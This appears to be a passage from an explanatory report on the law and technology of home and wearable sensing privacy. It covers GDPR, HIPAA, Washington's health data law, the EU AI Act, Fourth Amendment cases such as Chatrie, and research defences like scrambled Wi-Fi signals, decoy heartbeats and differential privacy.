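In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the restrictions on sensitive data apply whether or not the information revealed is true. About 95% of the positive results in the earlier Parkinson's example were wrong, but a European company with those results would still hold health data about everyone flagged.

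It is less clear whether the raw signal counts as health data before anyone has run the model. A broad reading would include it, because a month of chest movements could reveal apnoea. But voices, footsteps and shopping lists can also reveal illness, so this reading would make almost everything health data. A narrow reading has a worse flaw, because it would let a company collect the signal under the ordinary rules and decide years later to look for disease. The company would then need a legal basis for the new use, but the recordings would already exist.

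The United States has no general equivalent. Its medical privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health care providers, health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and companies that handle data for them. A hospital that sends a patient home with a bedside radar must protect the recordings under HIPAA, but if the patient buys the same radar in a shop, the manufacturer usually has no duties under the law.

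HIPAA protects step counts from a workplace wellness programme if the programme is part of a group health plan, but not if the employer runs it separately. Few employees are likely to know which kind they have joined.

Washington State tried to close the gap with its My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024. It covers vital signs, bodily functions and health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the product or service the person asked for, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. The Act protects anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, including visitors from other states. It doesn't protect people acting as employees, which could exclude a nanny whose employer has a radar in the nursery.

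Individuals and the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. The first private lawsuit, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, filed in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, so it gives little guidance on how a court would treat a bedroom sensor.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies nationwide to health apps and devices that HIPAA doesn't cover. Since July 2024, the rule has explicitly covered apps and trackers that can draw information from several sources, such as a watch and a phone. If someone obtains the data without the user's authorisation, the company must tell its users and the FTC. It also counts as a breach if the company itself shares the data without permission.

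In the first two cases under the rule, both from 2023, the discount medicine service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and the maker of the fertility app Premom $100,000. The FTC accused both of passing health data to advertising or analytics companies without telling users. Neither case involved sensing people at home. The rule also applies only after health data has been disclosed without the user's permission. It doesn't stop a watch maker from inferring depression and keeping the result to itself, or from sharing the result with the user's permission.

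### May AI draw the inference?

The AI Act regulates certain inferences directly. It bans some uses, requires companies to tell people about others, and imposes duties such as record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the high-risk duties but left the existing bans in place.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
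| Ban on using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on live remote identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for permitted emotion recognition, sensitive categorisation and remote identification | 2 December 2027 |

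Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Act's transparency duties generally kept their August 2026 date. The organisation using a system must inform the people the system analyses, according to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

The delay may permanently exempt some systems. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company with a gait-recognition product therefore has a reason to launch it before the 2027 deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

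The emotion ban applies to wearables and radar as well as cameras. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* discusses chest straps, earbuds and headbands that measure heart-rate variability and breathing. An employer who used such data to infer that a worker was angry or sad would violate the ban. The Commission's guidelines also rule out general monitoring of stress at work, the misuse that Dobosz and colleagues warned about.

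An employer may use AI to detect fatigue in a pilot or driver, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. A call centre may track anger in its customers but not in its employees. It may also use emotion recognition to train staff if it doesn't share the results with the personnel department or let them affect anyone's career.

These distinctions leave health inferences largely outside the bans. The European Commission gives "identifying whether a person is sick" as an example of what is not emotion recognition, and health is not on the list of traits that nobody may infer from biometric data. The AI Act therefore doesn't ban a company from looking for signs of Parkinson's in a customer's breathing. If the product counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from August 2028. A model that detects depression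 is harder to classify because depression is an illness, but the guidelines mention detecting it as a medical use of emotion recognition.

The Act's rules on identification depend largely on who uses the system. A Wi-Fi network that compares passers-by with stored walking patterns fits the Act's definition of remote biometric identification, and so would the opt-out list described earlier. The police may use such a system live in a public space only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack. If they analyse the recordings later, the system is high-risk but not banned. The ban on live use also does not apply to a café owner who wants to recognise regular customers.

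The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a practice the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR. The café owner would normally need each person's explicit consent, which someone walking past the window hasn't given. The AI Act's ban on building recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping wouldn't protect that person, because it covers only images of faces.

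### May the police use it?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. If a police method counts as a search, officers usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only with good reason to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and found unusual heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The government argued that the device detected only heat leaving the building. The majority called it a search because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details they could otherwise have discovered only by entering. The majority also mentioned radar, then in development, that could detect people through walls.

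In *United States v. Denson* (2014), officers in Kansas with an arrest warrant for a man who had violated his parole used a handheld radar to detect someone inside his house before they went in. A federal appeals court said using such a device without a search warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions". It didn't answer them, because the officers had enough other reasons to think he was at home.

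The government can argue that *Kyllo* doesn't apply to devices in general public use. This weakness matters more each year because tens of millions of American routers can now detect motion. An officer in a parked car who analysed a home's Wi-Fi signals could argue that the equipment was just an ordinary laptop. The resident would have a stronger reply, that the public doesn't use laptops to detect people breathing behind walls. *United States v. Karo* (1984) also supports the resident. In that case, the Supreme Court held that tracking a radio beeper into a private home was a search because it could show whether an object or person was there at a particular time.

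A log held by an internet provider raises another problem, because the police don't do the sensing themselves. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this doctrine to seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used.

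The US Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a bank robbery, police in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google first supplied data on 19 users without names, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that users had chosen to turn on Google's Location History.

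The majority rejected both arguments. Even two hours of records can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and in any case the amount of information doesn't decide whether something is a search. On whether users had chosen to share the records, the majority noted that Google prompted them repeatedly, sometimes warned that their phones wouldn't "work correctly" without the feature, and didn't explain how precise the records were. It added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in.

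Much of this reasoning helps the customer when applied to a motion log. The log describes the inside of a home, which the court protects most strongly, and *Karo* suggests that mere presence there is private. The customer can also check the log in an app, much as Google's users consulted their location records as a kind of personal journal. A court could therefore reasonably hold that police need a warrant for even one evening of the log.

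The government would have some good replies. Few people need their router to detect motion, whereas phones are almost indispensable. Comcast leaves the feature off until the customer turns it on, and its terms mention disclosure in investigations, while Google's prompt did not mention the police. A motion log also doesn't cover trips outside the home, such as a visit to a clinic, or identify who was moving. These differences make the outcome uncertain, though a customer who accepts a long contract to get burglar alerts has hardly chosen to give the police a record of movement in their home at night.

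*Chatrie* was also divided, with six justices voting for the result and three against (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had opted in to sharing his location, an argument that would apply even more strongly to a router. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had written the *Denson* opinion as an appeals judge, agreed with the result but would have treated the location records as Chatrie's own papers. That approach could apply to a household's motion history, although Comcast's computers create and store it.

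Even if the police normally need a warrant for a motion log, they can act without one in an emergency, and courts may admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers relied on it in good faith. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a divorce lawyer who obtains the log with a subpoena. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, limits what communications companies may voluntarily give the government, but it allows disclosure with the customer's consent. It is unclear whether the Act covers motion logs, or whether accepting Comcast's terms would count as consent.

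Companies can also store such records where they cannot access them. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the court it could no longer answer this kind of warrant.

### Who answers for a household's own sensor?

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person engaged in a purely personal or household activity. Without this exemption, someone who kept a birthday calendar would have the same legal duties as a business. The exemption also means that a host who checks motion history in an app usually has no duties to a guest under the GDPR.

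The exemption doesn't cover sensing that reaches beyond the household. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and the footage helped the police identify two suspects. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that this was not a purely household activity because the camera covered a public space. The ruling didn't require him to take the camera down, but he needed a legal justification for the recording, and the court noted that protecting his family and property could provide one.

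An English county court reached a similar conclusion in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), under the UK's version of the GDPR. A man's doorbell and cameras recorded his neighbour, and the judge was especially troubled that they could pick up conversations well beyond his property.

Wi-Fi sensing through a shared wall resembles these cases. It may be harder to justify, because the owner can point a camera away from the neighbour's door but can't aim a router so precisely. But the neighbour would have to show that the log contains information about an identifiable person, and an entry that could have been caused by either the neighbour or the owner's cat might not be enough.

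It is unclear whether the AI Act's duties for users of AI systems apply to household employers. The duties don't cover personal, non-professional use, and a family could argue that childcare qualifies. But someone who monitors a nanny is managing an employee, which is hard to call purely personal, and the European Commission defines a workplace broadly enough to include a private home where someone works for an employer. The seller of an emotion-reading baby monitor aimed at such families would have a weaker argument, because the exception covers only the user.

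The GDPR's household exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for household activities, such as the company behind a home sensor. An internet provider that stores the sensor's log is therefore subject to the GDPR, even if the host is exempt.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and therefore no single household exemption. A partner who uses a motion log to track someone around the house may break state stalking or harassment laws. Federal wiretapping law is less useful because it protects the contents of communications, and a motion log contains none. For the same reason, it might not cover an outsider who reads unencrypted beamforming feedback. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a wiretapping case to continue over data that Street View cars had collected from unencrypted home networks, but those data included emails and passwords.

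### A guest in front of the router

Suppose Clara has turned on motion sensing in her router, and her internet provider stores the log under her account. Daniel stays with her for a weekend, and she hasn't told him about the sensor. The log shows movement in the hall at 11:20 on Saturday, while Clara is at work, and movement around 03:00 on both nights.

In the EU, the household exemption probably covers Clara, but the provider still has duties under the GDPR. The log is certainly personal data about her. It is less clear whether it is also personal data about Daniel, because the provider doesn't know he exists. If the provider could reasonably find out who was there, it would need a legal basis for keeping his data. Its contract with Clara isn't enough, since Daniel never signed it, so the provider would have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh his.

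Daniel would also find it hard to use his rights. The GDPR lets people ask a company for their data, but a company that can't identify someone doesn't have to collect more information just to answer the request. Daniel would have to prove that he was the person in the hall, which would mean telling the provider where he spent the weekend.

In the United States, the entries at 11:20 and 03:00 are neither biometric data in Illinois nor medical records under HIPAA. If the provider said that it didn't store such logs and did so anyway, the FTC could treat this as a deceptive business practice, but Daniel couldn't sue under the FTC's law himself. His position changes if the provider does more with the signal:

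| What the provider does | Under EU law | Under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Records only that something moved | The GDPR applies if Daniel is identifiable; the AI Act adds almost nothing | Few specific rules |
| Infers that Daniel has insomnia | Health data, which normally needs his explicit consent | Washington requires consent if the result can be linked to him; most other states offer less |
| Recognises Daniel by his walk | Biometric data, which normally needs his explicit consent; high-risk duties under the AI Act from December 2027 | Covered in Washington; probably not covered by the Illinois biometric law |

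Suppose American police suspect Daniel of a burglary on Saturday morning and ask the provider for the log. If *Chatrie* applies to motion records, they need a warrant. If they get the log without one, Daniel might still be unable to keep it out of court, because a defendant can object only to a violation of his own rights, and the account is Clara's. His best argument rests on *Minnesota v. Olson* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that an overnight guest has a reasonable expectation of privacy in the host's home. A cleaner who came for two hours would have a weaker claim, because in *Minnesota v. Carter* (1998) the court denied that protection to two men who had visited a flat for a few hours to package cocaine. Neither case involved records held by a company, so even Daniel couldn't be sure of winning. The log might also help him, since movement in the hall at 11:20 supports his claim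 that he was in the flat, but he would need Clara or a court order to get it.

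## Technical protections and their costs

The law usually applies after a sensor has recorded someone. Technical protections can work earlier, by scrambling the signal, adding noise to the data, keeping the data on the device or switching the sensor off. Researchers have tested most of the newer protections only in laboratories or simulations, and most protect against outsiders rather than the company that runs the sensor.

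### Encrypting or blurring Wi-Fi feedback

The obvious way to protect beamforming feedback is to encrypt it. The router would still receive the exact angles, so it could aim its signal as well as before. An outsider would learn little more than when a device sent each report. They could still measure CSI from the packets themselves, but the LeakyBeam experiment suggests this works much less well through a wall.

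IEEE 802.11bi, a privacy amendment to the Wi-Fi standard, mainly aims to stop outsiders from following a phone by its network address and other identifiers. That would make BFId harder to use, because the attacker Todt and colleagues imagine relies on the address to learn whose walk is whose. But a new address doesn't change the angles in the feedback report. The amendment would stop this leak only if it also encrypted the report and both the router and the phone supported it. It isn't clear that the amendment does encrypt the report. Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025) write in *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback* that ordinary Wi-Fi hardware has no built-in defence against such inferences.

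One proposal keeps the present report format, so existing routers could still read it. A phone already rounds each angle in its report to the nearest of a fixed set of values. If 64 values cover a full circle, they are about 5.6° apart, and an angle of 20° becomes 22.5°. Under the proposal, the phone would sometimes send the next nearest value, 16.9°, instead. The router would then aim its signal slightly off, and an outsider would see movements that never happened.

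Seif and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. An attacker used the feedback to decide whether a person was standing, walking, jogging or running. Guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. For this test, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the angles with random nearby values. They ran 1,000 trials and compared the strength of the aimed signal with that of a perfectly aimed one.

| Angles randomised | Attacker's errors | Average signal strength |
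|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 99% |
| 30% | Over 50% | Over 75% |
| All | About 73% | About 54% |

When the phone randomises 30% of the angles, the attacker is still right almost half the time. Randomising also weakens the signal, which would barely affect a laptop near the router but might disconnect one at the edge of its range. A link that needs at least 90% of the ideal signal strength would lose about 80% of its packets if the phone randomised 70% of the angles.

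The simulation doesn't show whether random rounding would hide that somebody is home or who they are. Sending fewer reports would probably protect people even less, since BFId's accuracy barely fell when Todt and colleagues removed some of the reports.

### Scrambling the signal itself

Protecting the feedback does not protect CSI, which any receiver within range can measure. In *Let It Beam*, Alghisi, Perin and colleagues (2025) have the transmitter keep changing how it divides the signal among its antennas, which makes an outsider's CSI fluctuate even when nobody moves. The distortion stays the same throughout each packet, so a laptop can still decode the data. A device that knows the secret pattern can remove the distortion and sense the room normally.

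The team built a prototype from software-defined radios (programmable research equipment) and used it to locate a person. Accuracy fell to about 20% for an unauthorised receiver and stayed close to 100% for an authorised one. Earlier systems had bigger drawbacks. BeamDancer runs on ordinary Wi-Fi devices but also blocks authorised sensing, while mimoCrypt allows authorised sensing but sends packets that ordinary devices can't decode. The new design needs a few extra fields in the packet header, so authorised sensing would have to wait for a future standard. It also protects only against someone who listens to the household's own signals, not against an outsider who brings a radar.

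Cheap devices with one antenna can't divide their signal in this way. *Invisible Walls* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivISAC, a system that scrambles the signal with a separate panel called a reconfigurable intelligent surface. The panel has many small elements that can each change the phase of the wave they reflect. PrivISAC aims the transmitter at the panel and gives each row of elements two settings. An algorithm chooses the settings so that both send almost the same signal towards the laptop but very different signals towards the person. The panel then switches at random between a few combinations. An authorised receiver has the sequence and can correct for it.

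In a first test, the team used a panel of 8 by 16 elements and four combinations while someone repeated a sliding hand gesture. The gesture made a regular pattern in the CSI without the panel, but the CSI looked disordered when the panel was used. This shows that the principle works, though a trained model may still find usable information in a pattern that looks random on a chart.

PrivISAC costs less than a jammer that transmits and receives at once, but the household still needs a panel and a directional antenna. The panel needs a clear line of sight to the transmitter, the laptop and the person. The transmitter also needs the person's approximate location, which PrivISAC assumes it gets from CSI, so the household's own equipment has to locate people in order to hide them from others.

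### Decoy heartbeats

A person can also carry the protection. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *PrivyWave*, put an inflatable silicone pad covered in aluminium foil in the wearer's chest pocket. A pump makes the pad swell and shrink at three false heart rates, for example 53, 79 and 101 beats a minute, so a sensor picks up four rhythms, one of them real. An authorised sensor uses a key listing the false rates to filter them out. Because the pad physically moves, it works against sensors that use radar or inaudible sound.

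The researchers tested it on 13 people aged 22 to 35, who sat about 30 cm from the sensor. They processed each recording once with the key and once without it, and compared both results with readings from a chest strap. The errors are in beats per minute.

| Sensor | Average error without the key | Average error with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 21.3 | 5.8 |
| Sound | 42.0 | 9.7 |

The decoys clearly misled the unauthorised sensors, but the authorised radar's error of 5.8 beats a minute is still large. A pulse of 70 could appear as 64 or 76, and for one participant the radar was off by 17 beats a minute on average. A doctor checking whether a drug had slowed a patient's heart could easily miss a change of that size. Every recording in the main experiment included the decoys, so it is unclear how much of the error came from them and how much from people moving in their chairs.

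Gao and colleagues also prove that an attacker who sees four rhythms can hardly do better than a one-in-four guess at which is real. The proof assumes that the real rate and the false ones come from the same range of likely values and that the attacker knows nothing else about the person. In practice, an attacker who knows that the person is a healthy student sitting still could tell that 101 beats a minute is unlikely to be the real pulse. The researchers acknowledge that someone could startle the wearer and see which rhythm changed. An attacker might also identify the real pulse by waiting, since it rises when the person climbs stairs and falls during sleep.

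The protection also varied from place to place. In a test with one person in a kitchen, the radar's error was 0.8 beats without the key and 1.0 with it, so the decoys gave no protection there. The researchers don't explain why. The pump needs an external power supply, so it can't be worn around town. The decoys also don't hide breathing, which Yang and colleagues used to detect Parkinson's disease.

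### What differential privacy guarantees

Once a device has taken a measurement, it can add noise before sharing the data. Differential privacy is a way of stating how much protection the noise gives. Take two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A method is differentially private if, for every possible output,

probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. No output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, where e is about 2.72. This limit is about 1.1 times when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and 148 times when ε is 5. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise. Many methods also allow a tiny probability, called δ (delta), that the limit fails.

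Suppose an internet provider wants to know how many of 1,000 homes are occupied at 20:00. Each router sends the true answer 75% of the time and the false answer 25% of the time. If Anna's router sends "occupied", she may be at home, or the router may have sent the false answer. That output is three times as likely if she is at home as if she is out, so e^ε = 3 and ε ≈ 1.1.

The provider can still estimate the total. If 600 homes are occupied, it should receive about

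600 × 0.75 + 400 × 0.25 = 550

reports of "occupied". It knows the percentages, so it can work backwards from 550 to 600, with a typical error of about 27 homes.

The protection weakens if the routers report every night. The router of someone who is always out at 20:00 would send about three "empty" reports for every "occupied" one, and after a few weeks the provider could be almost certain that the home is regularly empty then. Ten reports together can be up to 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times as likely to come from a home that is always empty at that hour as from one that is always occupied. Anyone making a privacy claim therefore needs to specify what ε covers, such as one report, one night or everything a person ever sends.

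Seif and colleagues' guarantee for the feedback scheme covers one report, but their simulated phone sends 1,000 a second. They argue that the total ε stays manageable because it grows only with the square root of the number of reports. Even on that assumption, 10,000 reports in ten seconds turn an ε of 0.1 into 10, which allows a probability ratio of about 22,000. The basic version also hides only differences within one rounding step, such as that between 17° and 22°, but not that between 20° and 60°. They describe another version that can send any of the permitted values, which gives a guarantee for all angles but makes the router aim less accurately.

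### Why the noise harms the useful measurement

The provider in the example can tolerate false answers because it needs only a total across many homes. A fall detector has to be right about one person, so it can't rely on averaging across homes to cancel out errors.

The guarantee also doesn't distinguish between facts that people want to share and facts they want to hide. Suppose a device adds enough noise to a short recording to reach ε = 1. If Anna and Ben are equally likely to have made the recording, an attacker can name the right one at most

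2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73%

of the time. But if walking and falling are equally likely, the fall detector faces the same limit. Noise aimed at particular features can do better, as long as identity and the useful information are in different parts of the signal. Often they aren't. The rhythm of someone's steps helps to identify them, and it also shows a doctor that they have started to limp.

Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two in *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*. Their software turns a few seconds of CSI into a chart of frequency against time and works out which parts matter most for the task. It adds less noise to those parts and more to the rest. The table shows the results at a stated ε of 1. The first three rows come from a public dataset with six people, and the last from the team's own recordings of 24 people.

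| Measure | Without noise | With noise | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person identified | 82.5% | 35.8% | 16.7% |
| Location identified | 71.2% | 38.9% | 20% |
| Activity accuracy | 89.7% | 86.3% | – |
| Error in breaths per minute | 0.92 | 1.18 | – |

Identification fell by more than half, while activity accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Spreading the noise evenly did worse on both, with 38.1% identification and 82.4% activity accuracy.

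These results look too good for the stated guarantee. After the noise was added, the software could still reconstruct each six-second breathing pattern with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.92 without noise. Such a close reconstruction makes it easy to tell one recording from another, which an ε of 1 should prevent. The real noise was probably weaker than the paper states. The fall in identification may still be genuine, but it only shows how noise of unknown strength affected one attack, and other attacks might still succeed.

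Even a correct guarantee would cover only one recording of a few seconds. An hour contains 600 six-second recordings, and Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that protecting all of a person's recordings may require more noise.

### Sound without voices

Another approach is to remove the revealing part of the data before an app receives it. This works best when the app doesn't need that part. For example, an app that detects the sound of smoke alarms doesn't need people's voices.

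Deleting speech from a recording doesn't fully protect the speaker's privacy. In *FeatureSense*, Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) tested several earlier filters and found that the remaining sounds could still reveal a speaker's age, sex or ethnicity. Of these filters, Kirigami, which detects speech and cuts it out, hid the words best but leaked the most about the speaker.

FeatureSense gives an app about 35 simple measurements for each half-second of sound instead of the sound itself. The measurements include the loudness, how often the wave crosses zero, and how much energy lies below 500 Hz. The researchers left out those that describe pitch or the shape of the mouth and throat. They then tested the rest on voice recordings and removed two more groups of measurements that helped a model guess the speaker's sex.

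With the remaining measurements, a model recognised 50 kinds of everyday sound, such as rain and barking, with 81.2% accuracy. Models that tried to predict a speaker's sex, age group or ethnicity from three options each were right 30%, 40% and 31% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a separate test, cough detection was 85.3% accurate, compared with 86.1% from full audio, while accuracy in predicting ethnicity fell from 66.1% to 38.9%. The processing is light enough for a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, which needed less than 40 milliseconds for each half-second of sound.

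This is one of the more practical protections, but it suits only some tasks. A voice assistant has to recognize words, so it can't use this method. The method hides who coughed but not that someone did, which reveals who it was if only one person lives in the home. Chhaglani and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might still recover something about the speaker. To test whether words leak, they checked how closely the measurements follow the resonances that form vowels, but they did not try to reconstruct speech.

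FeatureSense protects users from an app maker only if the app can't get the original audio some other way. The researchers therefore want to build it into the operating system or the microphone's software. For now, it is a software library that developers can choose to use.

### Coarser and artificial wearable data

For wearables, the simplest protection is to keep less detail, because activity totals identify far fewer people than raw movement data do. But doctors need some of that detail. Gao and colleagues put the tremor of Parkinson's disease at 4 to 12 Hz, and a sensor has to take at least two readings per cycle to capture a vibration, so

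2 × 12 = 24 readings a second.

That is nearly the sampling rate at which WristPrint identified people. A researcher who wants to study the full range of tremor can't lower the rate much further, so they would have to protect the data by restricting access. Coarse data also allow health inferences. Google's LSM-2 estimated hypertension from one set of values a minute.

Researchers can also share a synthetic version of a dataset. An algorithm measures patterns in the real records, adds noise, and then generates records of artificial people that follow roughly the same patterns. *Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a study of about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont, who wore Oura rings and filled in weekly surveys about stress and sleep.

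Removing names left some risk. Researchers linked four records in the ring data to records in the survey data by comparing the week, the stress score and the hours of sleep. Neither dataset contained names, so to identify anyone, an attacker would still have needed to know who had given the survey answers.

The researchers then generated artificial versions of the data with different values of ε and repeated two analyses. One predicted stress from survey answers, with a score of 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The other estimated how much a student's stress score changed with each hour of sleep beyond their usual amount.

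| Data | Stress prediction score | Change in stress per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.710 | −0.90 |
| ε = 20 | 0.641 | −0.94 |
| ε = 10 | 0.693 | −0.21 |
| ε = 5 | 0.680 | −0.32 |
| ε = 1 | 0.386 | +0.13 |

Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend ε = 5 as a compromise. This setting works well for predicting stress but shrinks the measured effect of sleep by about two thirds. At ε = 1, students who sleep longer than usual would appear more stressed in the artificial data. The errors don't fall steadily as the noise is reduced, so someone with only the artificial data can't tell whether a particular result matches the real records. The artificial data are useful for trying out an analysis, but scientists should check important findings on the real records.

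The protection is also hard to judge. An ε of 5 allows a ratio of 148, which is a weak formal guarantee. Yet a membership inference attack on eight of the linked records did little or no better than guessing, even at ε = 10. That result is encouraging, but the test covered only eight records and one kind of attack. Students also answered surveys week after week, so the guarantee covers all of a student's data only if the privacy calculation treats those weeks together.

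### Keeping the data on the device

A device can avoid many of these problems by not sending its raw data to the company. A radar could analyse its echoes on its own chip, delete them and send a message only when someone has fallen. A hacker who broke into the company's server would find no breathing recordings, and the police couldn't obtain them from the company. But the device needs a more powerful chip, and its maker loses recordings it could have used to improve the model.

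Processing data on the device keeps the raw signal private, but the device can still share what it infers. A controlling partner could still get an alert each time someone leaves the bedroom. Encryption doesn't hide when a sensor sends data, so a sensor that transmits only when it detects movement reveals that movement to anyone who can see its traffic. A company can also withdraw local processing, as Amazon did when it removed the setting that kept some Alexa recordings on the device.

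Federated learning lets a company improve a model without collecting the recordings. The company sends the current model to each device, which trains it on local data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A server averages the changes from many devices and sends out a new version.

The changes can still reveal the data behind them, a leak that Chhaglani and colleagues also mention. Suppose a very simple model estimates stress as

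weight × heart rate + constant.

Suppose a phone trains a model that multiplies heart rate by a weight and adds a constant, then sends the changes in both to a server. After training on one reading, the weight changes in proportion to the error times the heart rate, and the constant changes in proportion to the error alone. If the changes are 2.4 and 0.04, the server can divide the first by the second to get the exact heart rate, 60 beats a minute. Real models have millions of weights and train on many readings at once, so recovering a reading is much harder but sometimes still possible. Cryptography can help by letting the server see only the sum of many people's changes. Adding noise to the changes gives a formal privacy guarantee but makes the model less accurate. The finished model may still allow membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was used to train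 it.

### Switches, lights and the company's own access

A switch that physically disconnects a smart speaker's microphones is the easiest protection to understand, and it works whatever the software does, but it also stops the assistant from working. Software switches are less reliable. For example, Android's privacy switches did not stop camera apps from reading the motion sensor that Ji and colleagues used to recover speech.

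An indicator light, even a reliable one, only informs people, and it can't help someone in another room or next door.

Turning off a router's motion detection should stop the router from logging movement, but it doesn't stop an outsider from using the Wi-Fi signals to sense people. Some routers also let their owners turn off beamforming. This stops the feedback reports but leaves CSI exposed, and it makes the connection slower or less reliable for distant devices. Switching off Wi-Fi altogether removes both the reports and the CSI, but few households would accept that for long. A guest who doesn't have the password can't change any of these settings.

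Data are hardest to protect from the company that supplies the sensor. A router needs feedback about the channel to aim its signal, so encryption can't hide that feedback from the router. Scrambling systems such as PrivISAC are meant to let authorised devices sense normally, and the household's router would usually be authorised. If the company writes the router's software, it can decide what happens to the measurements after the router has unscrambled them. Adding noise helps only if the device does it before the data reach the company, and the customer has to trust the company to make sure that happens.

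Someone wearing PrivyWave could protect their pulse by refusing to give the company the key, but the router would still detect that they were at home and moving. A customer who turns off WiFi Motion is relying on Comcast's software to stop detecting motion. Replacing the router with one bought in a shop would remove Comcast's software from the home, but the customer would then have to trust the new manufacturer and its updates.
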